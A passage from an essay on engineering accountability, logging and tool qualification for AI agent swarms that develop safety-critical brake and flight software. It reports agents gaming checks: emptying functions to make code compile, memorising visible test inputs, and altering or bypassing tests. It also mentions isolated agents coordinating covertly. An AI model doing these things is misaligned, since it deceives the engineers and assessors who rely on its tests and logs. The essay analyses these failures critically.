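2 × √(ln(4/α) / 2n)

where n is the number of replays of each kind and α is the accepted chance of a false report. With n = 100 and α = 0.05, this allowance is about 30 percentage points, so Audita would not report the 25-point difference. With 1,000 replays of each kind it falls to about 9 points. The rule is cautious, and a standard statistical test would accept the 25 points. But either way, the engineers have to rerun the rest of the project hundreds of times for each suspect step. What they learn is that the step makes such failures more likely, which falls short of showing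 that it caused this one.

### When a log counts as evidence

Developers use ordinary logs to find bugs, and nobody has a reason to falsify them. An assessor or accident investigator needs a log that can be trusted even when someone has a motive to falsify it. Such a log has to meet four conditions.

A traceability record must identify the agent, the exact version of its language model, and its instructions and settings. The label "coding agent" is too vague if the provider can update the model under the same name. Each agent, including every temporary helper, also needs its own signing key, because a shared account would hide which agent wrote a test for a brake routine, for example.

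The log must contain every input that the agent's software passed to the language model, including the version of each file and the result of each tool call. Audita's references to earlier messages are not enough, because the agent chooses what to cite, and its choice has the same weakness as a stated reason. The software that runs the agent can record the inputs without relying on the agent's account. This record must also cover every channel. That is hard to guarantee, since supposedly isolated agents found a way to coordinate in the July 2026 incident.

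The log must also preserve the order of events. If the design agent changes the motor's delay while the coding agent is working, an investigator has to know whether the coding agent read the old figure or the new one. The clocks on two computers may disagree by more than the time between the events, so timestamps may not show which came first. A signed message that contains the fingerprint of another message must have been written after it.

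Finally, the agents must not be able to alter the stored log. A separate system should accept new entries and refuse changes to old ones, and somebody outside the project should hold the log's fingerprints. Even an agent that isn't trying to deceive anyone might delete part of a log, for example if its job is to remove duplicate files. Fingerprints protect only the entries they already cover, so they should be taken at short intervals.

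The brake company keeps its log in the repository that all five agents can edit. When the assessor asks about the night the coding agent tested its own routine, the project manager can show her the messages but cannot tell her which version of R1 the agent had read or whether anyone has changed the log since.

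## Accountability for a swarm's work

The assessor could use a complete log to find out which agent changed a figure, when, and what it had read beforehand, but not who is accountable for the change. An agent cannot pay compensation or lose a licence, so accountability has to rest with people and companies. However, the people involved with a swarm make few of its decisions.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

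Suppose that the brake routine the coding agent both wrote and tested turns out to be faulty. "Who was responsible?" could then be any of four questions:

- **Who or what caused the failure?** The coding agent did, by writing the faulty line. Methods for finding the decisive step in a log address only this question.
- **Whose role was it to prevent the failure?** The company's head of testing holds that role, whether or not he did anything wrong.
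- **Who is liable?** The law may require somebody to pay compensation, and this will usually be a company.
- **Who is answerable?** The project manager let agents claim one another's tests. He owes the people affected a justification for that decision, and they may fairly blame him if his reasons are poor.

The answers can differ without contradicting one another. A company may owe compensation even though nobody who worked there did anything blameworthy.

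### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in "The responsibility gap" (2004) that some machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Applied to a swarm, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is fairly to blame for a harm only if she could have known that it might happen and had enough control to prevent it.
2. No person has enough knowledge of a swarm's decisions, or enough control over them, to meet that condition.
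3. The agents themselves are not the kind of thing that anybody can sensibly blame.
4. When a swarm causes harm, therefore, nobody is fairly to blame.

Matthias wrote about machines that keep learning in use, so even their makers cannot predict them. An operational swarm comes close to this. The second premise is weaker for a development swarm, because people can examine the code it writes before any car uses it. The first premise concerns what a person could have known, and an engineer who had the file but never opened it has a poor excuse. Responsibility for a development swarm's work therefore depends a good deal on whether people could realistically have examined it in the time they had.

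In a 1980 article on public officials, Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. He argued that individual officials can still be responsible for what they contributed. A swarm makes the problem harder because many of the contributors are agents, and the people involved may each have done no more than write an instruction or approve a summary.

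One way to address the accountability gap is to assign responsibility by role before the work starts. British safety practice already does this by naming an owner for each risk. Naming an owner guarantees that somebody has to explain a failure, but it does not make it fair to blame an owner who could not see what the agents were doing or stop them.

Another reply is that the manager can be blamed for the earlier decision to use the swarm. A driver who sets off with ice all over the windscreen cannot excuse himself by saying that he did not see the pedestrian. Similarly, a manager who starts a swarm knowing that nobody can predict its work has chosen to take that risk. He also controls which files the agents can change, what checks their work must pass and whether it goes into a product. This seems right to me when the risk was unreasonable. It does not cover a manager who took every sensible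 precaution and was unlucky, but human engineering teams have bad luck too, and it is not obvious that somebody must be to blame for it.

In practice, the wrong person may get the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. In a development swarm, that operator is probably the engineer who approved the agents' work.

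In their article in INCOSE's magazine, Wach and colleagues list accountability among the things that have stayed constant through five decades of AI. They say humans bear responsibility when systems fail because AI systems are tools, "however sophisticated". This is hard to dispute as a statement about who can be sued or asked for reasons. But it does not identify which humans are responsible, and calling a swarm a tool does not give its users the knowledge and control that people normally have when they use tools. The article also describes auditing many agents as an open problem. If it is, a company may be sure that some human is responsible and still be unable to determine which one.

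### What a signature certifies

Nobody who approves a new aircraft has read all of its software. The chief engineer signs because other people have signed for the parts. Each of them read the work, understood it and had something to lose by approving it carelessly, and she can contact them with questions. When a swarm does the work, her signature may be the only one left. It can then still mean that she accepts the remaining risk or has seen enough test evidence, but not that someone she trusts has understood each part.

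Engineering licensing rules offer one standard for judging such a signature. In the United States, a licensed professional engineer must be in "responsible charge" of the work she approves. The National Society of Professional Engineers cites a model law that defines this as "direct control and personal supervision of engineering work". The engineer must take part from conception to completion, and either make the engineering decisions herself or supervise, direct and control the people who do. Reviewing documents after others have prepared them, without involvement in the design, does not qualify.

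Under this definition, an engineer who reviews the agents' work only after they have finished is not in responsible charge, even if she reads every line carefully. She might qualify without reading every line if she divided up R1's 150 milliseconds, decided which agents could change the division and stepped in during the run. Her case would be stronger with an orchestrated pipeline than with a swarm, because in a pipeline she can direct each hand-off. It would also depend on whether an agent can count as one of the "others" an engineer supervises, which NSPE's statement does not address.

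The rule might not bind the brake company even if it were American, because many states don't require engineers who work for manufacturers to be licensed. The assessor can still use the rule as a test by asking what the signer decided while the work was under way.

Professional bodies agree that a person must remain responsible. The American Society of Civil Engineers (2024) holds that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's professional judgement. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) describes the authority to sign off engineering work as personal, so an engineer cannot delegate the responsibility to a tool. It advises engineers to treat AI outputs as preliminary inputs that need verification. A position statement on AI from the National Society of Professional Engineers would extend the standards of licensure to people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems that directly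 affect public safety. Those standards could then apply to the project manager who starts the swarm as well as the engineer who signs off its work.

These statements are clear about who holds the role, but much less clear about how to perform it when a swarm does the work. The notice for NSPE's *AI and the Licensed Engineer*, a webinar planned for 14 October 2026, describes a working group that is still examining what agentic AI means for a licensed engineer's obligations. Until such groups answer that question, a rule against delegating responsibility could easily turn the signer into Elish's crumple zone. To prevent that, an employer has to give her enough time to check the work and the authority to refuse it.

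### Checks that engineers want

Engineers seem to want a human check, at least when models pass between companies. In *Cross-Organizational SysML Model Integration*, Li, Brix and Husung (2026) surveyed 29 people who work with system models, including engineers at manufacturers and suppliers, consultants and academics. When asked what AI support they would accept for combining models from different organisations, 24 chose a semi-automatic arrangement in which a human must verify the result. The other five would let AI only make suggestions. Nobody chose to work without AI or to use a highly automated arrangement with optional review.

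Twenty-six of the 29 respondents rated AI useful or very useful for analysing the structure and meaning of a model, and 24 for finding conflicts in meaning, but only 16 for suggesting how to convert a model from one company's modelling method to another's. This preference makes sense for accountability, since an engineer can look at a reported conflict and dismiss it, whereas a converted model may contain mistakes that nobody has pointed out to her. Respondents also rated conflicts over names and meanings as the most serious problem. The brake company would have such a conflict if a supplier started R1's clock at a different moment.

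The survey is small, and just over half of the respondents rarely or never exchange models with other organisations. Most answers date from May to July 2025, before agents could do much of what they do now, and the questions were about AI assistance rather than swarms. The survey is evidence of what some engineers would like. A preference for mandatory verification is easy to express in a questionnaire.

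### How much people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. The measure of output was the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it is merged into the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

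The company roughly reached its target after ten months, but reviewing did not keep up:

| | Early 2025 or before the change | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing, relative to early 2025 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

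Human effort increased even though the percentages fell. If the shares and the volumes refer to the same periods, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before. But the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11% of the old volume to 32% of a volume three times as large.

Reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. An assessor cannot tell from the record whether an approval without comment followed a careful reading of good code or no reading at all.

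He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and bug fixes did not become unusually common soon after AI-written changes. AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same developer in the same month, and they received about 9% more comments. The decline came from the volume of work. These measures can miss defects that take a long time to appear, and discovering a defect late is much less serious in the business software this company sells than in a brake controller. The figures also come from a single company that was unusually keen on AI, so they do not give a rate for the industry.

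### A million lines in eleven days

A more extreme case shows what it would take to read all the code that agents write. The creator of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, wanted to move its code from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude at a time did this in 11 days in May 2026. In each workflow, one copy wrote or repaired code, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. Because the workflows fixed this order, the arrangement was a pipeline, although a very large one. At the peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

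The old code had 535,496 lines without comments, and the final change added 1,009,272 lines. Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk, in a 2009 study called *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, found 200 lines an hour or fewer to be an effective speed for reviewing code. At that speed, one person would need

535,496 / 200 ≈ 2,700 hours

to read as many lines as the old code had, and

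1,009,272 / 200 ≈ 5,000 hours

to read every added line. At 1,700 working hours a year, the second figure comes to about three years. Sumner estimates that writing the new version by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, so having a human read all of it would have used up roughly the labour that the agents saved. Finishing the reading within the same 11 days would have taken 57 people working eight hours a day. The calculation is rough, because Kemerer and Paulk studied programmers reviewing their own training exercises, and somebody else's code may take longer.

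Sumner read a lot of the code himself, side by side with the original, but he did not rely on reading all of it. Bun's existing test suite makes over a million checks and works whichever language Bun is written in. He confirmed that the tests were running, checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences between the two versions, and changed the agents' instructions when he saw a bad pattern. For example, when he asked for code that compiled, some agents emptied the functions that caused errors. He merged the new version after every test had passed on every platform, but did not yet think it was ready for release.

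Users and developers later found 19 faults that the old version did not have, and the team has fixed them all. In one, a necessary line of code sat inside a check that Rust removes from released programs, so it worked in the developers' test builds but not in the product. Most of the 19 arose where code looked the same in both languages but behaved differently, so a tired human reader could well have missed them too. Kemerer and Paulk's reviewers, working at the recommended speed, found only somewhat more than half of the defects in code.

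Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in presenting the port as a success, but his account is unusually specific about what went wrong. It describes a reasonable basis for approving a program that developers can repair with an update. The brake company has no working older controller with a million checks, and its customers would not accept 19 faults in their brakes.

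The company could instead let its reviewers set the pace. Suppose three engineers can each spend ten hours a week on careful reading. Together they can review 6,000 lines a week, which the Bun agents at their peak would have written in under five minutes. The company has to decide which 6,000 lines matter most and what other evidence it needs for the rest. If an engineer's signature covers code that nobody has read, the signed document should state this and name the tests she relied on.

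### Liability under European law

A victim can receive compensation without anyone being found at fault. EU Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, without proof of negligence, and expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Products placed on the market earlier remain under the 1985 rules.

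An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive makes this easier in two ways that matter for swarms. Once she has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and she has shown that they are likely. It is unclear whether the first rule covers a log that the manufacturer never kept. But a manufacturer without a log will find it hard to rebut either presumption, so it has a financial reason to keep a good one.

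If several companies are liable for the same damage, each is liable for all of it, and they can settle their shares among themselves afterwards. The victim can therefore be compensated without first resolving the problem of many hands. A manufacturer can sometimes escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. A swarm's unpredictability would probably not be enough, because the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect.

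The directive gives a victim no obvious claim against the company whose language model wrote the code, because in a development swarm the model is not part of the car. This differs in an operational swarm, where the model is a component of the product. The directive does not decide whether an individual engineer is at fault, and national negligence and criminal laws apply separately.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically and to let people understand, override and stop them. Organisations that use such systems must keep the logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee the systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (2026), reports that an amending law in force since 27 July has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk and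 until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

These duties probably would not require the brake company to log its development swarm, even after 2028, and the AI Act may never specify how to oversee one. The Act classifies systems mainly by their use, and writing software for brakes is not on its list. For AI inside a car, it mostly leaves the requirements to the EU's separate vehicle-approval rules.

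### Three suppliers and one reserve

In an invented case set in 2027, the brake company buys its pedal sensor, computer and wheel motors from three suppliers, each with its own swarm. The suppliers' agents can all edit a shared interface file, which lists the delay each part may add to R1. The delays total 130 milliseconds, with 20 in reserve.

One night, each of the three swarms makes a change that needs more time. The sensor supplier's agents add a filter, the computer supplier's agents add a self-check, and the motor supplier's agents choose a cheaper motor. Each swarm works on its own copy of the file, finds 20 unused milliseconds and takes all of them. Because the agents changed different rows, the company's software merges the three versions without reporting a conflict. The delays now total 190 milliseconds.

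In the morning, the company's systems engineer receives a summary of 340 changes and has two hours to approve it. Three entries are marked "within reserve". She approves the summary. Under the project manager's rules, changes within the reserve do not need a new test of the delay from pedal to disc. Some months later, a driver brakes at 100 kilometres an hour. The brakes engage 40 milliseconds after R1's limit, and the car travels an extra 1.1 metres in that time. It hits the back of a stationary lorry and the driver is injured.

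Each supplier can truthfully say that the brakes would have been late even without its change, because the other two changes alone bring the total to 170. All three can say this, so it excuses none of them. The three changes caused the delay together, as the two filters did in the earlier example of tracing a failure.

The systems engineer's role was to approve the interface, and only her name is on the approval. She had about 21 seconds for each change. If she could have refused or asked for more time, she should explain why she did not. If the company expected her to approve whatever arrived, she was a moral crumple zone.

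The project manager bears more responsibility. He let three swarms edit one file without a program to add up its rows, and he waived the test that would have revealed the delay. He needed to know only that several agents could take the reserve, not which ones would, and he was able to prevent it. The suppliers' managers should explain why their agents could claim a shared reserve without asking the others. There is no responsibility gap here, although many parties were involved.

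The injured driver could claim against the carmaker and the brake company if she can show that the extra 1.1 metres contributed to her injuries. A supplier might reply that its part met the approved specification and that the fault lay in the overall design. A court would have to decide that, but neither the carmaker nor the brake company could plausibly argue that the defect was undiscoverable, because adding five numbers would have revealed it.

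Perhaps nobody would be to blame if the company had added up the delays, repeated the test and given the engineer enough time, and the agents had still made a mistake that no known method could reveal. The driver's compensation would then depend on whether her country allows undiscoverable defects as a defence.

After the accident, the assessor asks for a list of who will decide, before the next run, which agents may change the interface, who owns the reserve and when a new test is needed. The project manager returns the list with the systems engineer's name beside every item. The assessor sends it back and asks how many hours the engineer will have for this work and whether she can stop the run.

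## Qualifying a swarm as an engineering tool

The systems engineer in the invented brake project will never have time to check everything the agents produce. Engineers already face this problem with ordinary tools such as compilers, because hardly anyone reads the processor instructions a compiler produces. Safety standards let a company either check everything a tool produces or gather evidence that the tool is reliable enough for the company to skip some of the checking. Gathering that evidence is called tool qualification.

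*A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework* (2021) adds that the tool's user is fully responsible for qualifying it, and that a qualification holds only for a specific application. A supplier can help by delivering a kit with the tool's requirements, instructions, error messages and test reports. But the provider of a language model could not sell the brake company an agent already qualified for every job.

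### How three standards grade a tool

Part 8 of ISO 26262 grades a tool with two ratings. Tool impact is TI1 if a malfunction could neither put an error into a safety-related product nor let one through, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection depends on the work around the tool. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* gives the wording: TD1 means a high degree of confidence that the company will prevent or detect a malfunction and its wrong output, TD2 means a medium degree, and TD3 covers all other cases. The two ratings together give a tool confidence level (TCL):

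| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A higher tool confidence level (TCL) means that the company needs more evidence, not that it has more confidence in the tool. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At TCL2 and TCL3, the company has to use at least one of the four methods that itemis' *Tool qualification* lists: relying on a record of earlier use, assessing how the maker developed the tool, validating the tool by testing it against its requirements, or using a tool developed to a safety standard. For products at ASIL D, ISO 26262 recommends the last two most strongly.

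Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA support for ISO 26262 tool qualification* points out that impact, detection and the resulting level all depend on how a project uses the tool. The same program can therefore need extensive qualification in one company and none in another.

In aviation, DO-178C governs software on aircraft, and its companion DO-330 governs the tools. A company has to qualify a tool if it relies on the tool to meet one of DO-178C's objectives and does not verify the output, according to Rapita Systems, a maker of test tools. Three criteria then set the demand:

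1. The tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could insert an error.
2. The tool automates a check and could miss an error, and the company also uses its results to drop or reduce some other work.
3. The tool could miss an error, but the company uses it only for the check it automates.

Suppose that an analysis program looks for numbers too large for the memory set aside for them. If it only replaces an engineer who did the same search by hand, it falls under criterion 3. If the company also removes the code that guards against such numbers in flight, it falls under criterion 2. The criterion and the software's level, from A (failure could be catastrophic) to D, determine one of five tool qualification levels, of which TQL-1 is the strictest:

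| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* explains that DO-330 began as the text of DO-178, so the two documents look alike at first glance. Qualifying a tool at TQL-1 is therefore comparable to developing flight software.

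IEC 61508, the general standard from which several industries derived their own, sorts tools into three classes. According to Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?*, the class depends on whether a tool can introduce an error or fail to detect one. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, generates nothing that contributes to the running program. A T2 tool tests or verifies, so it can miss a defect but cannot create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that contributes directly or indirectly to the running program.

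### The brake team, classified twice

The brake company now has to rate its agents under ISO 26262. The ratings, like the rest of the example, are invented. The company lists each use of each agent, the errors the agent could make, and the measure that would catch each error. It starts with the coding agent, which writes the routine that sends the brake command. The routine could run too slowly, send the wrong command for an extreme pedal reading, or overwrite memory that belongs to another routine. Any of these errors could affect braking, so the company rates the agent's tool impact as TI2.

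In the first case, people do the checking. An engineer reads the routine against its requirement. Testers who have not seen the agent's explanation write tests from the same requirement and run them on the real processor. A qualified compiler translates the code. If these checks are as thorough as ISO 26262 requires for code at ASIL D, the company can claim TD1. The coding agent is then at TCL1 and needs no qualification, because the safety argument rests on the checks and would be the same whoever wrote the code.

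Now suppose that the testing agents write and run all the tests, and nobody reads the code or the tests. The compiler is still qualified, but it will compile a routine with the wrong time limit as written. Only the testing agents can catch the coding agent's errors before they reach the car, and they run on the same language model, so they may make the same mistakes. The company has no evidence to support even medium confidence that the errors will be caught, so the rating is TD3. The testing agents also need a rating, since a defect they miss goes into production.

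| Use | Impact | When people check | When only agents check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent writes the routine | TI2 | TD1, so TCL1 | TD3, so TCL3 |
| Testing agents write and run the tests | TI2 | Not used | TD3, so TCL3 |

The company has not changed the coding agent, but it now has two kinds of agent to qualify, both at TCL3, the highest level, where before it had none. Semiconductor Engineering's *For SoC ISO 26262 compliance should all EDA tools be TCL1* calls it a common misconception that every tool has to reach TCL1, since a company may use other tools if it qualifies them. To use its agents, the brake company would have to find a way to qualify them.

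If these agents wrote level A flight software that nobody checked, the aviation criteria would require TQL-1 for the coding agent. A testing agent would need only TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the company also used its results to justify dropping code reviews. But any agent in this swarm can claim any open task. The coding agent has already claimed a test, and a testing agent could claim a routine to write. Unless the swarm's software prevents this, the company has to qualify every agent to TQL-1, the level required for the most demanding task it might claim.

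The company might argue that its testing agents deserve a better rating than TD3. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) offers some support. Sion and April planted 46 faults in three programs whose responses depend on earlier requests, then compared tests written by the agent that had built each program with tests written by a separate verifying agent. The builder's programs had been correct, but its tests missed subtle interactions. A verifier that started without the builder's conversation detected more of the faults (p = 0.006 after correction for multiple comparisons), though in rare cases its tests required a wrong result. A verifier from another provider detected no more faults than this one, although experiments with generated programs have found some benefit in mixing models.

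This is a good reason to keep the testing agents away from the coding agent's notes, but it doesn't establish a high degree of confidence. A better set of tests can still miss too much, and the programs were not brake controllers. Sion and April also require that the builder's side cannot start, configure or stop the verifier. The brake team doesn't meet this condition, because any agent can start a helper and instruct any other agent.

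A tool's rating can also rise without anyone deciding to raise it. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb et al., 2026) describes a coding assistant for car software that the supplier AUMOVIO tried for two weeks on live projects. It has separate functions for generating, editing and verifying code, so that developers don't have to rely on the agent to check its own output. Developers reported using the verify function most, including on code they had written themselves. The function's mistakes matter little as long as developers keep all their other checks, but if they start to read code less carefully because it has passed, the project depends on a tool that nobody has qualified for that role.

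Toolmakers are moving in the same direction. *Agentic AI Workflows* (2026), an article contributed to Electronic Design by the toolmaker TASKING, presents agents with a human in the loop as a practical way to speed up the verification of car software. The article suggests what vendors hope to sell, but it is not evidence of how well the approach works.

### What qualification assumes about a tool

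Validating a tool assumes that the company will use the same tool it tested. This assumption fails when a provider updates a language model remotely. Aviation has a procedure for updates to ordinary tools. *Impact of DO-178C on Software Tool Qualification* (Bhagat and Jingar, 2013) explores how a company can reuse an earlier qualification by analysing the impact of the changes. The maker of a compiler can list the parts it altered, and engineers can test those parts again. But retraining a language model can alter its output on any task, and nobody can list the differences in advance, so engineers have to assume that everything may have changed. A company can avoid this by running a model with fixed weights on its own servers, though it then goes without later improvements.

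The company must also state what the tool is supposed to do, in what DO-330 calls tool operational requirements. For a compiler, these are long but possible to write, because the definition of the programming language determines what each line of code means. A requirement such as "Develop the brake software" is far too vague for a tester to judge whether the tool has met it. The company could write usable requirements for a narrower job, such as turning a table of pedal positions and forces into a routine of a set form. An agent limited to that job would be easier to qualify but much less useful.

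The third assumption is that the tool behaves repeatably. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, allowed qualification only for tools that give the same output for the same input in the same environment. A language model that passes a test once may fail it the next time, so the company has to estimate an error rate. To show with 95% confidence that the coding agent gets fewer than one routine in a thousand wrong, the company would need the agent to write 2,995 routines without an error, because 0.999²⁹⁹⁵ is just under 0.05. Somebody would have to judge each routine reliably, and the company would have to repeat the whole test after an update to the model.

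That is expensive but conceivable for one agent with one job. For a swarm, the company cannot say beforehand which agent will do what, so it has no list of uses to rate. It could treat the whole swarm as a single tool that turns requirements into software. The agents' roles would then not affect the classification, but each test would be a complete project. At the price of the agents' C compiler, just under $20,000, running 2,995 projects would cost nearly $60 million, and the trial would still only cover projects like the ones in it.

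Agents also undermine the usually unstated assumption that a tool's errors do not adapt to the tests. A fault in a compiler does not change with the tests engineers choose, but an agent can revise its work to suit them. Sion and April cite experiments in which coding agents passed all the tests they could see but failed hidden ones, in some cases because the program had memorised the visible test inputs. In other experiments, agents altered or bypassed tests that conflicted with the specification. The brake swarm stops when every test passes, so a good score on those tests is poor evidence for qualifying it.

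Fixing the model's version and assigning the roles in advance would make some of these assumptions hold, but would also turn the swarm back into something close to a pipeline. It is easier to leave the agents unqualified and qualify a small program that checks their work. The program that adds up the delays under R1 has a fixed version, a one-sentence requirement and the same output every time for the same input. If the worst it could do is fail to detect an error, it would fall under DO-330's least demanding criterion. But it checks only the sum, and people still have to check whatever no such program covers.

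### Agents as developers

A company qualifies a programmer by showing that she is competent for the job and having other people review what she writes, not by setting her 2,995 exercises. In *Agentic AI in the next frontier of model-based software engineering*, an editorial in the journal *Software and Systems Modeling*, Chechik, Combemale and colleagues (2026) suggest treating agents in much the same way. They argue that agents challenge the traditional distinction between tools and developers. As co-developers, agents would produce ordinary models, code and tests, which others could review and analyse in the same way whether a person or an agent had written them. Chechik and colleagues would train agents to follow established methods such as the V-model, and would leave validation, assurance and accountability to human engineers.

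This view avoids several of the difficulties with qualification. Engineers also change over time and do not always give the same answer to the same question, and a team may rearrange its work halfway through a project. Standards deal with this by requiring checks on the work. But Chechik and colleagues only propose this approach in an editorial, and they accept that it is still unclear whether agents can reliably turn informal requirements into correct systems.

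Judging an agent's competence is harder than judging a person's. An engineer who has designed good brakes for five years can almost certainly add up a column of costs, so her employer doesn't test her on it. An agent's success at a difficult task is weaker evidence that it can do an easy one. The vehicle documents, for example, were convincing but contained impossible cost figures. People could compensate by reviewing all of an agent's work, but only if they had the time.

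If people review all the work, the company does the same checks whether it regards an agent as a tool at TCL1 or as a junior developer under supervision. The choice matters when agents review one another. If the company regards its agents as tools, it has to rate the testing agents and finds them at TCL3. If it regards them as developers, it may be tempted to count the testing agent as the "different person" whom ISO 26262 requires for some checks, and so to qualify nothing. Calling the agents developers provides no new evidence that they find each other's errors, so it should not reduce what the company has to show. The standard's rules on independence concern people with separate managers and separate interests, which two copies of one language model do not have.

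### What the new AI standards cover

Most new work on AI in safety standards concerns AI inside the product, so it applies to an operational swarm but not to one that only writes the brake software. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) points to tables in IEC 61508-3 that do not recommend AI at safety integrity level 2 or above, on a scale where 4 is the strictest. Those tables concern techniques in the safety software itself, so they do not settle whether an agent may write it.

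The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been drafting a joint standard for aircraft and air-traffic systems that contain machine learning. Their presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gives the draft's scope. The first issue covers only models that are trained by supervised learning, meaning from examples with known answers, and that do not keep learning in use. It goes no higher than level C, which excludes the functions whose failure would be most dangerous. The committee was aiming to publish in June 2026 and planned a second issue for techniques such as reinforcement learning. Language models learn mostly from unlabelled text and then partly by reinforcement, so the first issue does not cover them or groups of agents built on them.

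Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave generative AI, which includes language models, to a later extension, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported during EASA's AI conference that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A concept paper that EASA released for comment in June 2026 adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation, but it is guidance rather than a rule.

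Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists "trustworthy AI tools" as a separate strand of EASA's work for 2024 to 2027. In the United States, the FAA's *AC 20-115D* refers companies to section 12.2 of DO-178C for tool qualification. In July 2026, Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* described both regulators as still developing guidance on AI. A company that wanted agents to write flight software now would have to start from the three existing criteria.

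The ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469 comes closest to covering a development swarm. The report, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces, has separate usage levels for AI that engineers use only while developing a safety-related system. It also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and no sufficient methods were known for Class III when the report appeared. It describes deep-learning models, which include language models, as more likely to belong to Class II or III. A company that placed its coding agent in Class III would therefore have no recognised way to proceed.

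A technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is meant to follow and set requirements. Its scope includes using AI to design, develop and verify safety-related functions. According to BSI, the British standards body, it applies to all types of AI technology unless the text specifies otherwise. Language models that write brake software are therefore in scope, and so in principle are several of them working together, although the scope statement lists machine learning, but not groups of agents, for specific detail. Part 3, which will contain the worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

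## Hazard analysis and the safety case for a swarm

Until a standard covers groups of agents, the brake company has to show in its own safety case why it trusts brake software that a swarm developed. The company has to start with the hazards and their causes. Engineers usually look for causes by examining a system part by part, which works less well when a hazard arises from interactions between the parts.

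### When no part has failed

Engineers have long used two methods to find possible failures. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they list a system's parts, work out how each could fail, and trace the effect of each failure on the whole system. In fault tree analysis, they start from a harmful event and work back to the failures that could cause it, alone or together. Both methods suit component failures, such as a broken wire in a pedal sensor. But *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) recounts the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's argument that most accidents in complex systems with a lot of software start with unsafe interactions or poor control among components that each work as designed.

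The invented brake team could cause such an accident. The pedal sensor sends the computer a reading every 5 milliseconds. To guard against false readings, the coding agent adds a filter that waits for two more readings before the computer sends the brake command. This takes another 10 milliseconds and raises R1's total from 130 to 140. Meanwhile, to reduce traffic on the car's network, the design agent prepares a new interface under which the sensor sends a reading only every 15 milliseconds. A pedal movement may then wait 10 milliseconds longer for its first reading, so this change alone would also raise the total from 130 to 140.

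The testing agent tests the filter with the interface then in force, finds the delay acceptable and approves the change. An hour later, the design agent publishes the new interface. The filter now has to wait for two readings that arrive 15 milliseconds apart, and the total becomes

130 + 10 + (2 × 15) = 170 milliseconds

The program that adds up the budget does not catch this, because it adds 10 for the filter and 10 for the sensor and gets 150, which R1 just allows. An engineer doing an FMEA would probably list "testing agent passes a faulty change", but that doesn't cover this case, because the change met R1 when the testing agent passed it. She could add "approves too early", but nothing in FMEA would prompt her to.

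### STPA, step by step

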